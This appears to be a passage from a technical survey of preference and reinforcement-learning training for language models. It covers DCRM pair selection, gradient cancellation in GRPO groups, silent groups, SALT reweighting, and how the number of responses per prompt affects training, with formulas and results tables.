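Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, start from the opposite worry. If a good response also differs from a bad one in tone, layout and length, the model may learn those differences instead of the useful one. Their distance-calibrated reward margin favours pairs with a large difference in reward and few other differences:

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

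Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference in reward between the two responses, $e_\Delta$ is their edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model.

In experiments that trained three small models on several versions of UltraFeedback, datasets with a higher average DCRM gave larger improvements on AlpacaEval, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward difference alone and −0.51 for edit distance, so closer pairs went with better results.

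DCRM can also be used to choose training pairs. In one experiment, each prompt had five responses from Llama-3.2-1B. Training on the highest- and lowest-reward responses, the usual choice, gave a length-controlled win rate of 22.8%, while training on the pair with the highest DCRM gave 24.8%. The average edit distance within pairs fell from 434 tokens to 356, and the average reward difference from 0.042 to 0.036. For Llama-2-7B, the same change raised the win rate only from 22.36% to 22.41%, perhaps because that model's responses were already alike.

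Similarity between the two responses helped only when combined with a real difference in quality. When the method ignored the reward difference and simply picked the most similar pair, Llama-2-7B reached only 14.8%, little better than its 12.6% before training.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Zhang and colleagues' selection and DCRM agree on the pairs that matter most for redundant sampling, those with two nearly identical responses of equal quality. The selection excludes these pairs as too similar, and their DCRM is zero because equal quality makes the numerator zero. Zhang and colleagues did not hold quality constant, so their similar pairs may have done worse because they had smaller quality gaps. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, used a reward model they assumed to be correct and found that training on pairs with larger reward gaps consistently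 gave better results. Training on only the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

"Similar" also covers different ranges in the two studies. Two replies by different Reddit users are rarely near-duplicates, even if they are the closest of three. The close pairs that DCRM selected differed by hundreds of tokens on average. Neither study tested pairs that differ by only a word or two.

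The two rules conflict on pairs whose texts are nearly identical but clearly differ in quality, such as a sentence with the correct dose and the same sentence with the wrong number. REAL would discard such a pair, while DCRM would rank it near the top. Testing this would require training sets that vary similarity and quality gap independently, which neither study built. The displacement results are a reason for caution about training on such pairs even when the label is certain, since "No" over "Never" is also a minimal contrast.

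DCRM has its own weakness when a set contains many near-duplicates, because it can score them above pairs with much larger reward differences. A pair with an edit distance of 400, a log-probability difference of 30 and a reward difference of 0.06 scores about 0.000035. A pair that differs by one token, with a log-probability difference of 0.1 and a reward difference of 0.002, scores about 0.00024, nearly seven times as much. A reward difference that small could easily be scoring error, so a program that selects by DCRM would need a minimum reward difference to choose safely among near-duplicates.

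## How similar responses cancel in a group update

A DPO update uses only the difference between two responses' score gradients. Similarly, a GRPO update subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes whatever the score gradients of the group's responses have in common. This holds for any kind of reward, but the experiments described here all used verifiable rewards.

### What subtracting the mean removes

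Leave aside the KL penalty and the division by response length. At the first update on a fresh group, one prompt then contributes

$$g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the score gradient of response $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. The advantages add up to zero, because each is proportional to a distance from the group's mean and such distances always add up to zero.

Now split each score gradient into the group's average $\bar s$ and a remainder $\delta_i$, so that $s_i=\bar s+\delta_i$. Substituting gives

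$$g=\frac1G\Big(\sum_i A_i\Big)\bar s+\frac1G\sum_i A_i\,\delta_i=\frac1G\sum_i A_i\,\delta_i$$

The average score gradient cancels out, so the update depends only on how the responses' score gradients differ. If they are all identical, the update is zero whatever the rewards are.

Chang and colleagues, who give this derivation in *SALT*, also limit the update's length with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

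$$\|g\|\le\Big(\frac1G\sum_i A_i^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\frac1G\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2}=\Big(\frac1G\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

The first factor equals 1 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The update therefore can't be longer than the typical distance between a score gradient and the group's average. That distance is an average over responses, so drawing more responses of the same kind does not raise the limit.

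The bound on the update's size also holds for near-duplicates whose reward-model scores differ only slightly, even though dividing by the group's standard deviation gives them full-sized advantages. The update stays small because little of each response's gradient is left after the shared part cancels, but its direction may reflect scoring error instead of differences in quality.

### Three copies against one

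Suppose a group of four contains three copies of response $a$, each with reward 1, and one response $b$ with reward 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75\times0.25}=0.433$. Each copy of $a$ gets an advantage of $0.25/0.433=0.577$, and $b$ gets $-0.75/0.433=-1.732$. The update is

$$g=\tfrac14\big(3\times0.577\,s_a-1.732\,s_b\big)=0.433\,(s_a-s_b)$$

With one copy of each response, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the update is $0.5\,(s_a-s_b)$. The two extra copies of $a$ make the step slightly smaller but don't change its direction. With fifteen copies of $a$ and one of $b$, the factor of 0.5 falls to 0.242. With eight copies of each, it is 0.5 again, so sixteen responses produce the same update as two.

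Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove the general version for rewards of 0 and 1. Let $k$ of the $G$ responses have reward 1, and write $\hat p=k/G$ for their share. Each of these has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$, and each of the others has $-\sqrt{\hat p/(1-\hat p)}$. Collecting the terms gives

$$g=\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\;\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big)$$

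where $\bar s_+$ is the average score gradient of the correct responses and $\bar s_-$ that of the incorrect ones. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so Bay and Yearick call the result the group-standard-deviation identity. It is largest, at 0.5, for an even split. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, has the factor $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ instead, which is 0.19 for the group of four and 0.25 for one copy of each.

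Bay and Yearick describe the standard deviation as the length of the update, which is true in their one-parameter examples because the difference $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ is always 1. In a language model, the difference is a vector that varies in length and is short when the correct and incorrect responses are nearly alike. An evenly split group can therefore produce a very small update.

The identity also shows that further responses that are similar but not identical make $\bar s_+$ or $\bar s_-$ a better estimate of the average over all correct or incorrect responses. Fourteen paraphrases of one solution add little, because their average is close to any one of them.

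Near-duplicates among the incorrect responses don't improve the estimate from the correct ones, or vice versa. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that each correct response has a weight of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect responses. In a group of eight, a single correct response has a weight of 2.65, while each of seven correct responses has a weight of 0.38. The correct and incorrect responses always have equal total weight, so a lone correct response supplies half of the total weight even if it reached the right answer by luck.

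### Passages that responses share

Responses share passages more often than they match in full. A score gradient is a sum over tokens, so the same cancellation applies to a shared passage even when the rest of the text differs. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) considers two solutions to a school mathematics problem that begin identically, but one reaches the right answer and the other a wrong one. Their advantages are +1 and −1, so the gradient contributions from the shared opening cancel.

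With GRPO's usual division by response length, the updates to a shared opening cancel exactly only if the correct and wrong responses are equally long. If the correct response has 100 tokens and the wrong one has 200, each token of the opening has a net weight of $\tfrac12(1/100-1/200)=0.0025$, half of what the correct response alone would give it. The opening becomes more likely only because the correct response was shorter. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* also attributes a small residue in larger groups to uneven numbers of correct and incorrect responses. Such an imbalance can leave a residue only on a passage that some responses lack, since the group's advantages sum to zero.

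Researchers disagree about whether this cancellation does harm. *DaGRPO* (2025) argues that it makes the model unlearn or ignore valid patterns, because sound reasoning or correct grammar gets no credit if it also occurs in responses that went wrong later. A net update of zero would explain why the model ignores these patterns, but not why it unlearns them.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* that the cancellation is useful. They measured the log-probability of every token before and after single GRPO updates. For nearly half of the tokens, it moved against the sign of the response's advantage, and the shares of tokens that rose and fell were almost the same in correct and incorrect responses. The pattern largely disappeared when they trained on correct responses only.

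To first order, the log-probability of token $j$ changes by

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\;v_j\cdot\big(A_1v_1+A_2v_2+\cdots+A_Nv_N\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $v_k$ is the gradient of token $k$'s log-probability and $A_k$ is the advantage of the response it belongs to. The token's own advantage enters through only one of the $N$ terms. Using gradients of the last layer, Cheng and colleagues found that the other terms matter mainly when both tokens are the same word or word piece and the model was unsure of both. For two occurrences with probabilities $p_j$ and $p_k$, the term is proportional to $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$. That product is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5 and 0.0001 if both are 0.99.

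They checked this by removing selected tokens from the loss and repeating the update. Tokens that met both conditions had raised the target token's probability in 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for randomly chosen tokens.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the group update cancels whatever occurs equally in correct and incorrect responses and keeps whatever is more common in the correct ones. Training on correct responses alone mostly made formatting and template tokens more likely, while GRPO shifted the increase towards words that carry the reasoning. When they sampled continuations with and without particular tokens, the tokens that GRPO had made more likely led to correct answers more often than those it had made less likely. This gap widened as the number of responses per prompt rose from one to eight.

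Many training programs randomly split a batch into several smaller updates, which separates responses to the same prompt. Cheng and colleagues kept those responses together and balanced the numbers of correct and incorrect responses in each update. With both changes, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 31.9% to 36.1% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and from 49.1% to 50.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's ordinary training run had collapsed, so its gain partly reflects greater stability. Putting correct and incorrect responses into separate updates made performance substantially worse.

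The filter helps when responses differ in some parts, because those parts remain after the shared parts cancel. An exact duplicate of another response adds no differences for the filter to detect.

### Silent groups

A group is silent if all its responses get the same reward. Let $p$ be the probability that one response to the prompt gets reward 1. Since the program draws the responses independently, the probability that all $G$ are correct or all are incorrect is

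$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

If a model solves a prompt 95% of the time, the probability that a group of eight responses all succeed or all fail, and so contribute no policy gradient, is $0.95^8+0.05^8$, or 66%. If it solves the prompt half the time, the probability is 0.8%.

A group is silent when all its responses get the same reward, so eight quite different proofs form a silent group if they are all correct. But a model that almost always reaches the same answer has a chance $p$ of being correct that is close to 0 or 1, so it produces many silent groups.

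A group whose responses all receive the same reward can still move the policy if training includes the KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right in all 512 attempts or wrong in all 512. During training on these problems, the penalty dominated the update. It kept the policy near the reference model but provided no signal about the problems.

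Bay and Yearick used Big-Math to estimate how common silent groups are. Big-Math contains 215,608 problems and records how many of 64 attempts Llama-3.1-8B got right on each. They applied the formula to those solve rates, and for smaller groups they also drew directly from the recorded attempts. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, counted silent groups while training Qwen3-1.7B on 37,970 competition-style problems drawn at random.

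| Responses per prompt | Big-Math, formula | Big-Math, recorded attempts | Qwen3-1.7B during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 59% | 62% |
| 8 | 44% | 43% | 48% |
| 16 | 32% | 30% | 37% |
| 32 | 23% | not measured | 31% |
| 64 | 17% | not measured | not measured |

The rates are close, although the two sets of problems and the two models differ. In Koyluoglu's runs, each doubling of the group size removed only about a fifth of the silent groups, because most of them came from prompts that the model almost always or almost never solved. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B failed all eight attempts on 34.3% of the problems and succeeded in all eight on 17.1%.

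In Big-Math, 11.2% of the problems have a recorded solve rate of exactly 0 or 1, and Bay and Yearick assume these produce no gradient at any group size. This is probably too pessimistic for some of them. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 53% chance of no successes in 64 attempts, but a large enough group would eventually contain one.

Avoiding silent groups seems likely to improve training, and Koyluoglu's experiments test this. His method sorts prompts into bins by how often the untrained model solved them. Throughout training, it estimates which bins currently give mixed rewards and draws most prompts from those. Koyluoglu compared it with random selection at ten combinations of prompts per update and responses per prompt, tuning the learning rate separately for each method.

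The method removed between 55% and 96% of the silent groups. Accuracy on held-out problems changed by between −1.4 and +2.1 percentage points, with an average of +0.6. The share of silent groups removed did not correlate with the change in accuracy. For example, accuracy rose 0.9 points with four prompts and 32 responses each, where the method removed 95.5% of silent groups, and 2.1 points with 32 prompts and four responses each, where it removed only 56.5%. With only ten combinations, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.63 to +0.63, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

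The variation in prompt difficulty within an update was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.88. But when Koyluoglu deliberately increased that variation, accuracy improved much less than the correlation implied. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that checkpoints with more groups in which every response was wrong performed worse. This is weak evidence that silent groups cause harm, since a weaker model would produce more all-wrong groups and perform worse anyway.

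Reward-model scores seldom tie, so preference training that uses them has few groups in which every advantage is exactly zero. Scores from judges that use whole numbers can tie often. In either case, the formula above does not apply, because it assumes only two possible rewards.

### How large a group has to be

A larger group is less likely to be silent, and its share of correct responses is closer to the true probability $p$. Bay and Yearick use both facts to estimate how many responses a prompt needs. In a very large group, the factor in front of the update approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a smaller one, the share $\hat p$ varies by chance, and the average factor is lower because the square-root curve bends downwards. A second-order expansion around $p$ gives

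$$\mathbb E\Big[\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\Big]\approx\sqrt{p(1-p)}\left(1-\frac{1}{8Gp(1-p)}\right)$$

To reach a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the large-group value, the group therefore needs about

$$G\ge\frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)}$$

responses. For 95% of that value, the formula gives 10 responses when $p=0.5$ and 53 when $p=0.05$. The exact numbers are 11 and 69. The approximation is too optimistic for very hard or very easy prompts, where silent groups are common. With eight responses, a prompt at $p=0.5$ reaches 93% of the large-group value and one at $p=0.05$ reaches only 54%.

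Bay and Yearick conclude that using one group size for all prompts gives too many responses to prompts of medium difficulty and too few to the easiest and hardest ones. But their law describes only the average size of the factor. It holds the difference $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ fixed, so it does not measure how well the group estimates the direction of the update, or whether an eleventh response adds anything to the first ten. It also does not show whether a larger update is worth the computation needed to generate the extra responses.

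A simulated training run tested the formulas on 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy. The predicted share of silent groups matched the measured share almost perfectly ($R^2=0.999$), and both rose towards 1 as the policies learned to answer their prompts correctly. The simulation generates right and wrong answers exactly as the formula assumes, so the match confirms only the arithmetic. The counts from Qwen3-1.7B are better evidence about language models.

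### Measuring the cancellation

Chang and colleagues measured redundancy in the gradients themselves. Their first measure is the participation ratio. Arrange the inner products of $m$ score gradients in a matrix and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ be its eigenvalues. Then

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

This quantity equals 1 if all the gradients lie along one line, and $m$ if they have equal lengths and are all at right angles to each other. Like the Vendi score, it estimates how many different directions a set contains.

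Their second measure takes the advantages into account. With $u_i=A_i s_i$ for the contribution of response $i$, they define an effective sample size as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big\|\sum_i u_i\big\|^2}{\sum_i\|u_i\|^2}$$

$n_{\text{eff}}$ is zero if the contributions cancel completely, 1 if they are at right angles, and $m$ if they are identical. In the group of four, if $s_a$ and $s_b$ have length 1 and are at right angles, the participation ratio is 1.6 and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.5. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, the participation ratio falls to 1.08 and $n_{\text{eff}}$ falls to 0.15.

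The name "effective sample size" is somewhat misleading, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ measures how much the contributions reinforce each other, not how many different responses there are. With one copy of each response at right angles, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 1, and two more copies of $a$ raise it to 1.5 without adding any information.

Chang and colleagues computed both measures for groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 responses. Neither grew in proportion to group size. The participation ratio increased slowly, while $n_{\text{eff}}$ for plain GRPO fell in the larger groups. They found low values of both in several model families and in training on code.

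They also tested the bound on the update's length. As groups grew, the part of the score gradients that differed between responses rose as a share of the total and then levelled off, while the update became shorter. The update's length correlated with the bound at above 0.95 among groups of the same size, but at only 0.56 across all sizes.

Chang and colleagues infer that more responses help only if they add differences that remain after centring. The high correlations support the claim that these differences determine the length of the update. But the model does not necessarily learn less from a shorter update. Averaging over more responses also cancels random variation between them, which shortens the update and makes its direction more reliable.

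Their results show that $n_{\text{eff}}$ is a poor predictor of how well different methods learn. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and, separately, with DAPO, a variant that discards silent groups and draws replacements until the batch is full. Late in training, $n_{\text{eff}}$ was 0.31 for GRPO and 0.82 for DAPO, but average accuracy was 66.9% for GRPO and 65.8% for DAPO.

### The SALT reweighting

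SALT, the remedy that Chang and colleagues propose, keeps all the responses and changes their weights. For each batch of $m$ responses to several prompts, the program carries out these steps:

1. It computes the matrix of inner products between gradients and its participation ratio.
2. It keeps the leading eigenvectors of the matrix, roughly as many as the participation ratio. These describe the main patterns of similarity in the batch.
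3. It splits the list of advantages into the part that follows these patterns and the part that does not.
4. It adds the two parts back together, with a reduced weight on the second.

In symbols, if $a$ is the list of advantages, $P$ is the projection onto the leading eigenvectors and $[a]_+$ is $a$ with its negative entries set to zero, the new weights are

$$a'=Pa+\alpha\,(I-P)[a]_+,\qquad \alpha=\max(0,\,1-n_{\text{eff}})$$

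Less common directions get more weight when the cancellation is stronger. The second term uses only positive advantages, which keeps opposing contributions from cancelling again. Because of this restriction, the new weights for one prompt generally do not sum to zero, so some of the shared gradient that centring had removed returns to the update. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a biased estimate of the ordinary GRPO update and do not claim that it must improve the policy.

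SALT was tested on two distilled reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each model was trained on two sets of mathematics problems, using both GRPO and DAPO, with eight responses per problem. SALT raised accuracy by an average of 2.41 percentage points across four mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. It increased total training time by 7.7%, and by about 6% to 12% in individual settings.

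SALT did not improve every result. On the 2024 AIME competition, the smaller model trained with DAPO on one of the sets scored 0.5 points lower with SALT, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. In one setting, the larger model already scored 94.9% on MATH-500 and gained only 0.3 points. In most settings, the chance of solving a MATH-500 problem within eight attempts barely rose, since both models already solved nearly all of the problems that way.

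The gains were larger where training showed more cancellation:

| Benchmark | Cancellation during training | Gain from SALT, points |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 0.21 | 1.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 0.52 | 3.4 |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 0.55 | 3.7 |

This is what the diagnosis predicts, but the tasks also differ in many other ways. A more direct test replaced the leading eigenvectors with an equal number of random directions. Average accuracy was 51.2%, the same as plain GRPO, whereas the leading eigenvectors gave 53.6%. Adding more weight to positive advantages without any projection gave 51.1%. The gain therefore seems to depend on the choice of directions, although these comparisons cover only the smaller model and one training set.

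Storing a full gradient for every response would take far too much memory, so SALT uses only the gradient of the model's output layer, which turns the last hidden state into token scores. Chang and colleagues compared this substitute with full gradients on smaller models. The two sets of pairwise similarities had a rank correlation of 0.71, and the weights SALT would assign from each had a cosine similarity of 0.86. Agreement was weaker for early layers, with a correlation of 0.58. The substitute captures much of the pattern of similarity but can be inaccurate for individual pairs.

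Chang and colleagues leave noisier learned rewards to future work. In preference training, the less common directions may contain more of the reward model's errors, and SALT would amplify those errors too.

### Few directions but faster learning

A smaller study suggests that having few gradient directions is not in itself a reason to stop adding responses. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K with groups of two, four and eight responses. Every 50 updates, they stacked the responses' gradient contributions in selected layers into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_i$. They then calculated the matrix's effective rank as $(\sum_i\sigma_i)^2/\sum_i\sigma_i^2$.

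The rank stayed near 2 for all three group sizes. This is unsurprising for groups of two, since two responses cannot give a rank above 2. The groups of four and eight are informative because they could have spread over more directions, and they did so only weakly.

These figures are not comparable with SALT's participation ratios, which use eigenvalues. Those eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values, so large values dominate more. For singular values of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 3 but the participation ratio is 1.7.

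Mishra and colleagues attribute the low rank partly to advantages summing to zero. That constraint could remove at most one direction, and a group of eight seems to lack far more than that. They also hypothesize that responses to the same prompt have similar structure and therefore similar gradients, which would fit the overlap that *BPPO* measured.

Even so, training accuracy rose faster with larger groups. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to a better estimate of the contrast between correct and incorrect responses. That explanation is consistent with the identity, since the update for one prompt is a single vector, and averaging can make it more accurate without adding new directions. Larger groups are also silent less often, which probably helped. On a prompt that the model solves half the time, half of all groups of two are silent, compared with fewer than 1% of groups of eight. Mishra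 and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

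## How much each further response adds

The responses to one prompt can be nearly identical and still be statistically independent. Each is a separate draw from the same policy, so once the prompt and the policy are fixed, earlier responses don't affect later ones. Suppose the policy recommends a mirror for a small kitchen 90% of the time. The sixteenth response recommends a mirror with probability 0.9, whatever the first fifteen recommended. The responses are alike because the policy puts most of its probability on mirrors.

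Responses seem dependent when you look across prompts. If you don't know which prompt the program used, one response about mirrors makes it much more likely that the next will be about mirrors too, because the first is evidence about the prompt. Statisticians call this intraclass correlation, and it disappears once you know the prompt.

Further responses to the same prompt add little because the first few already give a precise estimate for that prompt, and more of them can't reduce the uncertainty about other prompts.

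### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an update uses $B$ prompts with $G$ responses each and averages some quantity over all of them, such as one component of the gradient. Let $V_b$ be the variance between prompts, meaning how much the prompts' true averages differ. Let $V_w$ be the variance of single responses around their own prompt's average. The variance of the overall average is then

$$\frac{V_b}{B}+\frac{V_w}{BG}$$

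Averaging over $B$ prompts divides both the between-prompt and within-prompt variances by $B$. Averaging $G$ independent responses per prompt divides only the within-prompt variance by a further factor of $G$. If a prompt's responses are almost the same in the quantity being averaged, the within-prompt variance is already close to zero.

The table shows four ways to divide a budget of 256 responses, with $V_b=1$ and $V_w=0.25$. The last column gives the effective sample size, which is the number of responses, each to a different prompt, that would give the same variance. Its formula is $BG/(1+(G-1)\rho)$, where $\rho=V_b/(V_b+V_w)=0.8$. *SALT* uses a different formula for its measure of the same name.

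| Prompts × responses | Variance of the average | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 0.063 | 20 |
| 64 × 4 | 0.017 | 75 |
| 128 × 2 | 0.009 | 142 |
| 256 × 1 | 0.005 | 256 |

With 16 prompts, the variance is 0.078 with one response per prompt, 0.070 with two, and 0.063 with sixteen. Adding more responses per prompt cannot bring it below 0.0625.

By this formula, it is always best to sample only one response per prompt, because the second term depends only on the total number of responses. GRPO requires more than one, since it scores each response against others to the same prompt.

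### Noise in the group's own average

When advantages depend on the group's average reward, each response's contribution to the gradient depends on the other responses' rewards. The responses are still independent, but their contributions are not, and the formula needs another term. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give the corrected version for a simplified GRPO update. It compares each reward with the average of the other $G-1$ rewards and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The expected squared error of the gradient is

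$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

Here $c_1$ is the variance between prompts, and $c_2$ is the within-prompt variance that would remain if each prompt's true average reward were known. The third term is the variance added by estimating that average from a few responses. If $c_2$ and $c_3$ are equal, the third term is as large as the second with two responses per prompt, 14% of it with eight, and 2% with 64. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of decomposition and likewise concludes that the extra term is negligible at the 64 responses used in *DeepSeekMath*.

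With the total $BG$ held fixed, a larger group increases the first term and shrinks the third. The error is smallest at

$$G^*=1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

If $c_1$ is 1 and $c_3$ is 0.25, as in the example above, this gives 1.5, so the smallest workable group of two is best. Gong and colleagues found much larger values of $c_3/c_1$ in real models. After 150 training steps, they sampled up to 3,200 prompts with 3,200 responses each and estimated the ratio on five sets of problems. It was 7 for converting numbers between bases, 28 for decimal arithmetic, 41 for prime factorisation, 291 for GSM8K and 507 for DAPO-Math-17k, a set of harder mathematics problems. The best group sizes are therefore about 4, 6, 7, 18 and 24, respectively.

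The formula and the measured ratios also show how much a poor choice of group size increases gradient error. The table gives this increase relative to the best group size, for the same total number of responses.

| Responses per prompt | Base conversion | GSM8K | DAPO-Math-17k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 73% | 78% |
| 4 | 0% | 19% | 21% |
| 8 | 19% | 4% | 6% |
| 16 | 73% | 0% | 1% |
| 32 | 187% | 2% | 0% |
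| 64 | 418% | 10% | 4% |

Groups of eight to 32 responses do nearly as well as the best group size on the two ordinary mathematics sets, but groups of 32 almost triple the error on base conversion.

In all five sets, the gradient varied far more within prompts than between them, which is surprising if the responses to a prompt are so alike. A likely reason is that a response's gradient depends on every word, including the many that don't affect its reward. Two paraphrases of one solution can therefore have quite different gradients, and averaging them removes some of the noise. The ratios are averages over prompts, so the within-prompt variance could still be tiny on prompts where the policy almost always writes the same thing. Gong and colleagues used only the last four of the model's 28 layers, and all the rewards were verifiable.

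The best group size also changes during training. Gong and colleagues re-estimate it every 50 steps from a separate sample of responses. They add an estimate at step 25 because the first estimate tends to be too large. Their estimator penalises group sizes whose predicted error is uncertain. Models trained this way did better than models trained with fixed group sizes, though training took modestly longer.

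### From five to 200 responses in DPO

DPO trains on two responses per prompt, so extra responses help only by widening the choice of pair. Xiao and colleagues tested how much this wider choice helps, scoring responses with a reward model instead of automatic checks. They used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one they had fine-tuned themselves and one its developers had trained to follow instructions. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, they drew between five and 200 responses and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one.

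As the number of responses per prompt grew, the fine-tuned Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval fluctuated, and the fine-tuned Mistral model's win rate tended to fall. The instruction-trained Mistral model improved slightly before it declined. The instruction-trained Llama model had a length-controlled win rate of 45.2% with five responses, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60, and 42.0% in an additional run with 400.

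Some slowing is unavoidable. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of five responses averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 averages 1.87, and the best of 200 averages 2.75. Going from five responses to 20 therefore raises the best reward by 0.7 standard deviations, while going from 20 to 200 raises it by only 0.9. But the best reward still rises, so the slowing can't explain why the trained models got worse.

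The choice of rejected response turned out to matter most. Xiao and colleagues picked seven points in each prompt's reward distribution, from the lowest reward to the highest, and trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. Before DPO, the instruction-trained Llama model had a win rate of 23.8%. With 200 responses per prompt, three of the pairings gave these results:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
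|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | Lowest reward | 43.1% |
| Highest reward | Two standard deviations below the mean | 48.1% |
| Highest reward | Two standard deviations above the mean | 25.9% |

The last pairing compares two very good responses, and the model learned almost nothing from it.

A simpler rule, which chooses the highest-scoring response in the whole set and rejects the lowest-scoring of five picked at random, also worked. With this rule, all four models improved as the set grew from five to 200 responses, although the gains slowed and the instruction-trained Llama model got slightly worse between 100 and 200.

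Xiao and colleagues attribute the original decline to overfitting to outliers. In support, they show that pairing the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. They also argue that the learning signal saturates as the reward gap grows. This argument is weaker because the DPO loss uses only which response won, not the reward model's scores.

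They measured rewards and did not count near-duplicates. Redundancy is one possible reason more responses helped so little, but it can't be the whole explanation, because choosing differently from the same 200 responses brought the improvement back.

### Two responses instead of sixteen

GRPO trains on every response it draws, so each one takes more compute and directly affects the update. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) reduced the group to two responses. They argue that a group's main purpose is to contrast better responses with worse ones, as DPO does, and that this doesn't require an accurate estimate of the average reward.

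With verifiable rewards, the two responses in a group of two have advantages of +1 and −1 if one is correct and the other incorrect, and zero otherwise. If the policy solves the prompt with probability $p$, a correct response's partner fails with probability $1-p$, so the correct response's average advantage is $1-p$. An incorrect response's average advantage is $-p$. These averages equal each reward minus the true average reward, so pairs estimate the right quantity over many updates, though any single pair estimates it badly. A very large group would give the same values divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

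Wu and colleagues compared training with groups of two and sixteen responses on mathematics problems, using two Qwen models and a third model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training with groups of two used an eighth of the responses and took 21% of the time. They calculated that it kept 98.1% of the performance achieved with groups of sixteen.

That percentage overstates the effect of training with groups of two, because it includes accuracy the models had before training. Averaged over five training runs and five benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy was 22.4% before training, 38.3% with groups of two and 39.4% with groups of sixteen. The gain with two responses was therefore about 94% of the gain with sixteen. Groups of two did worse in 19 of the 25 comparisons, including all fifteen with the 1.5-billion-parameter models. The largest gap was 4.9 points, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model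 on the AMC 2023 competition. When the models had 32 attempts at each problem, the averages were nearly equal, at 57.7% and 57.8%.

In a longer run, Wu and colleagues drew new groups to replace those that gave no gradient. Groups of two then overtook groups of sixteen and took less time. The researchers obtained similar results with groups of two on geometry problems with diagrams and on programming.

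The saving is large for a small loss, but this may not hold for reward models. Two near-duplicates with trivially different scores would get the same advantages as a good response and a bad one. Wu and colleagues leave continuous rewards to future work.

### How the best group size depends on the budget

Each doubling of the group usually brings less than the one before. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for web research with groups of different sizes, for the same number of updates each. Average accuracy was 24.8% with one response per prompt, 28.6% with two, 32.4% with four, 34.2% with eight and 34.9% with sixteen. The second response added 3.8 points, while the last eight together added 0.7, or less than 0.1 each. The method ranks positions in the text by the model's uncertainty instead of comparing total rewards, so the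 exact figures may not hold for GRPO.

These runs had the same number of updates, but a run with sixteen responses per prompt generated sixteen times as many responses as a run with one. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems using GRPO with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses per prompt. For a given number of different prompts, the largest groups gave the highest accuracy. For a given amount of computation, small groups were better when the budget was small, and large groups were better when it was large.

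Tan and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between the noise in each update and the resources it requires. Early in training, many noisy updates can make faster progress than a few precise ones. Later, the remaining improvements may be small enough for the noise to hide them.

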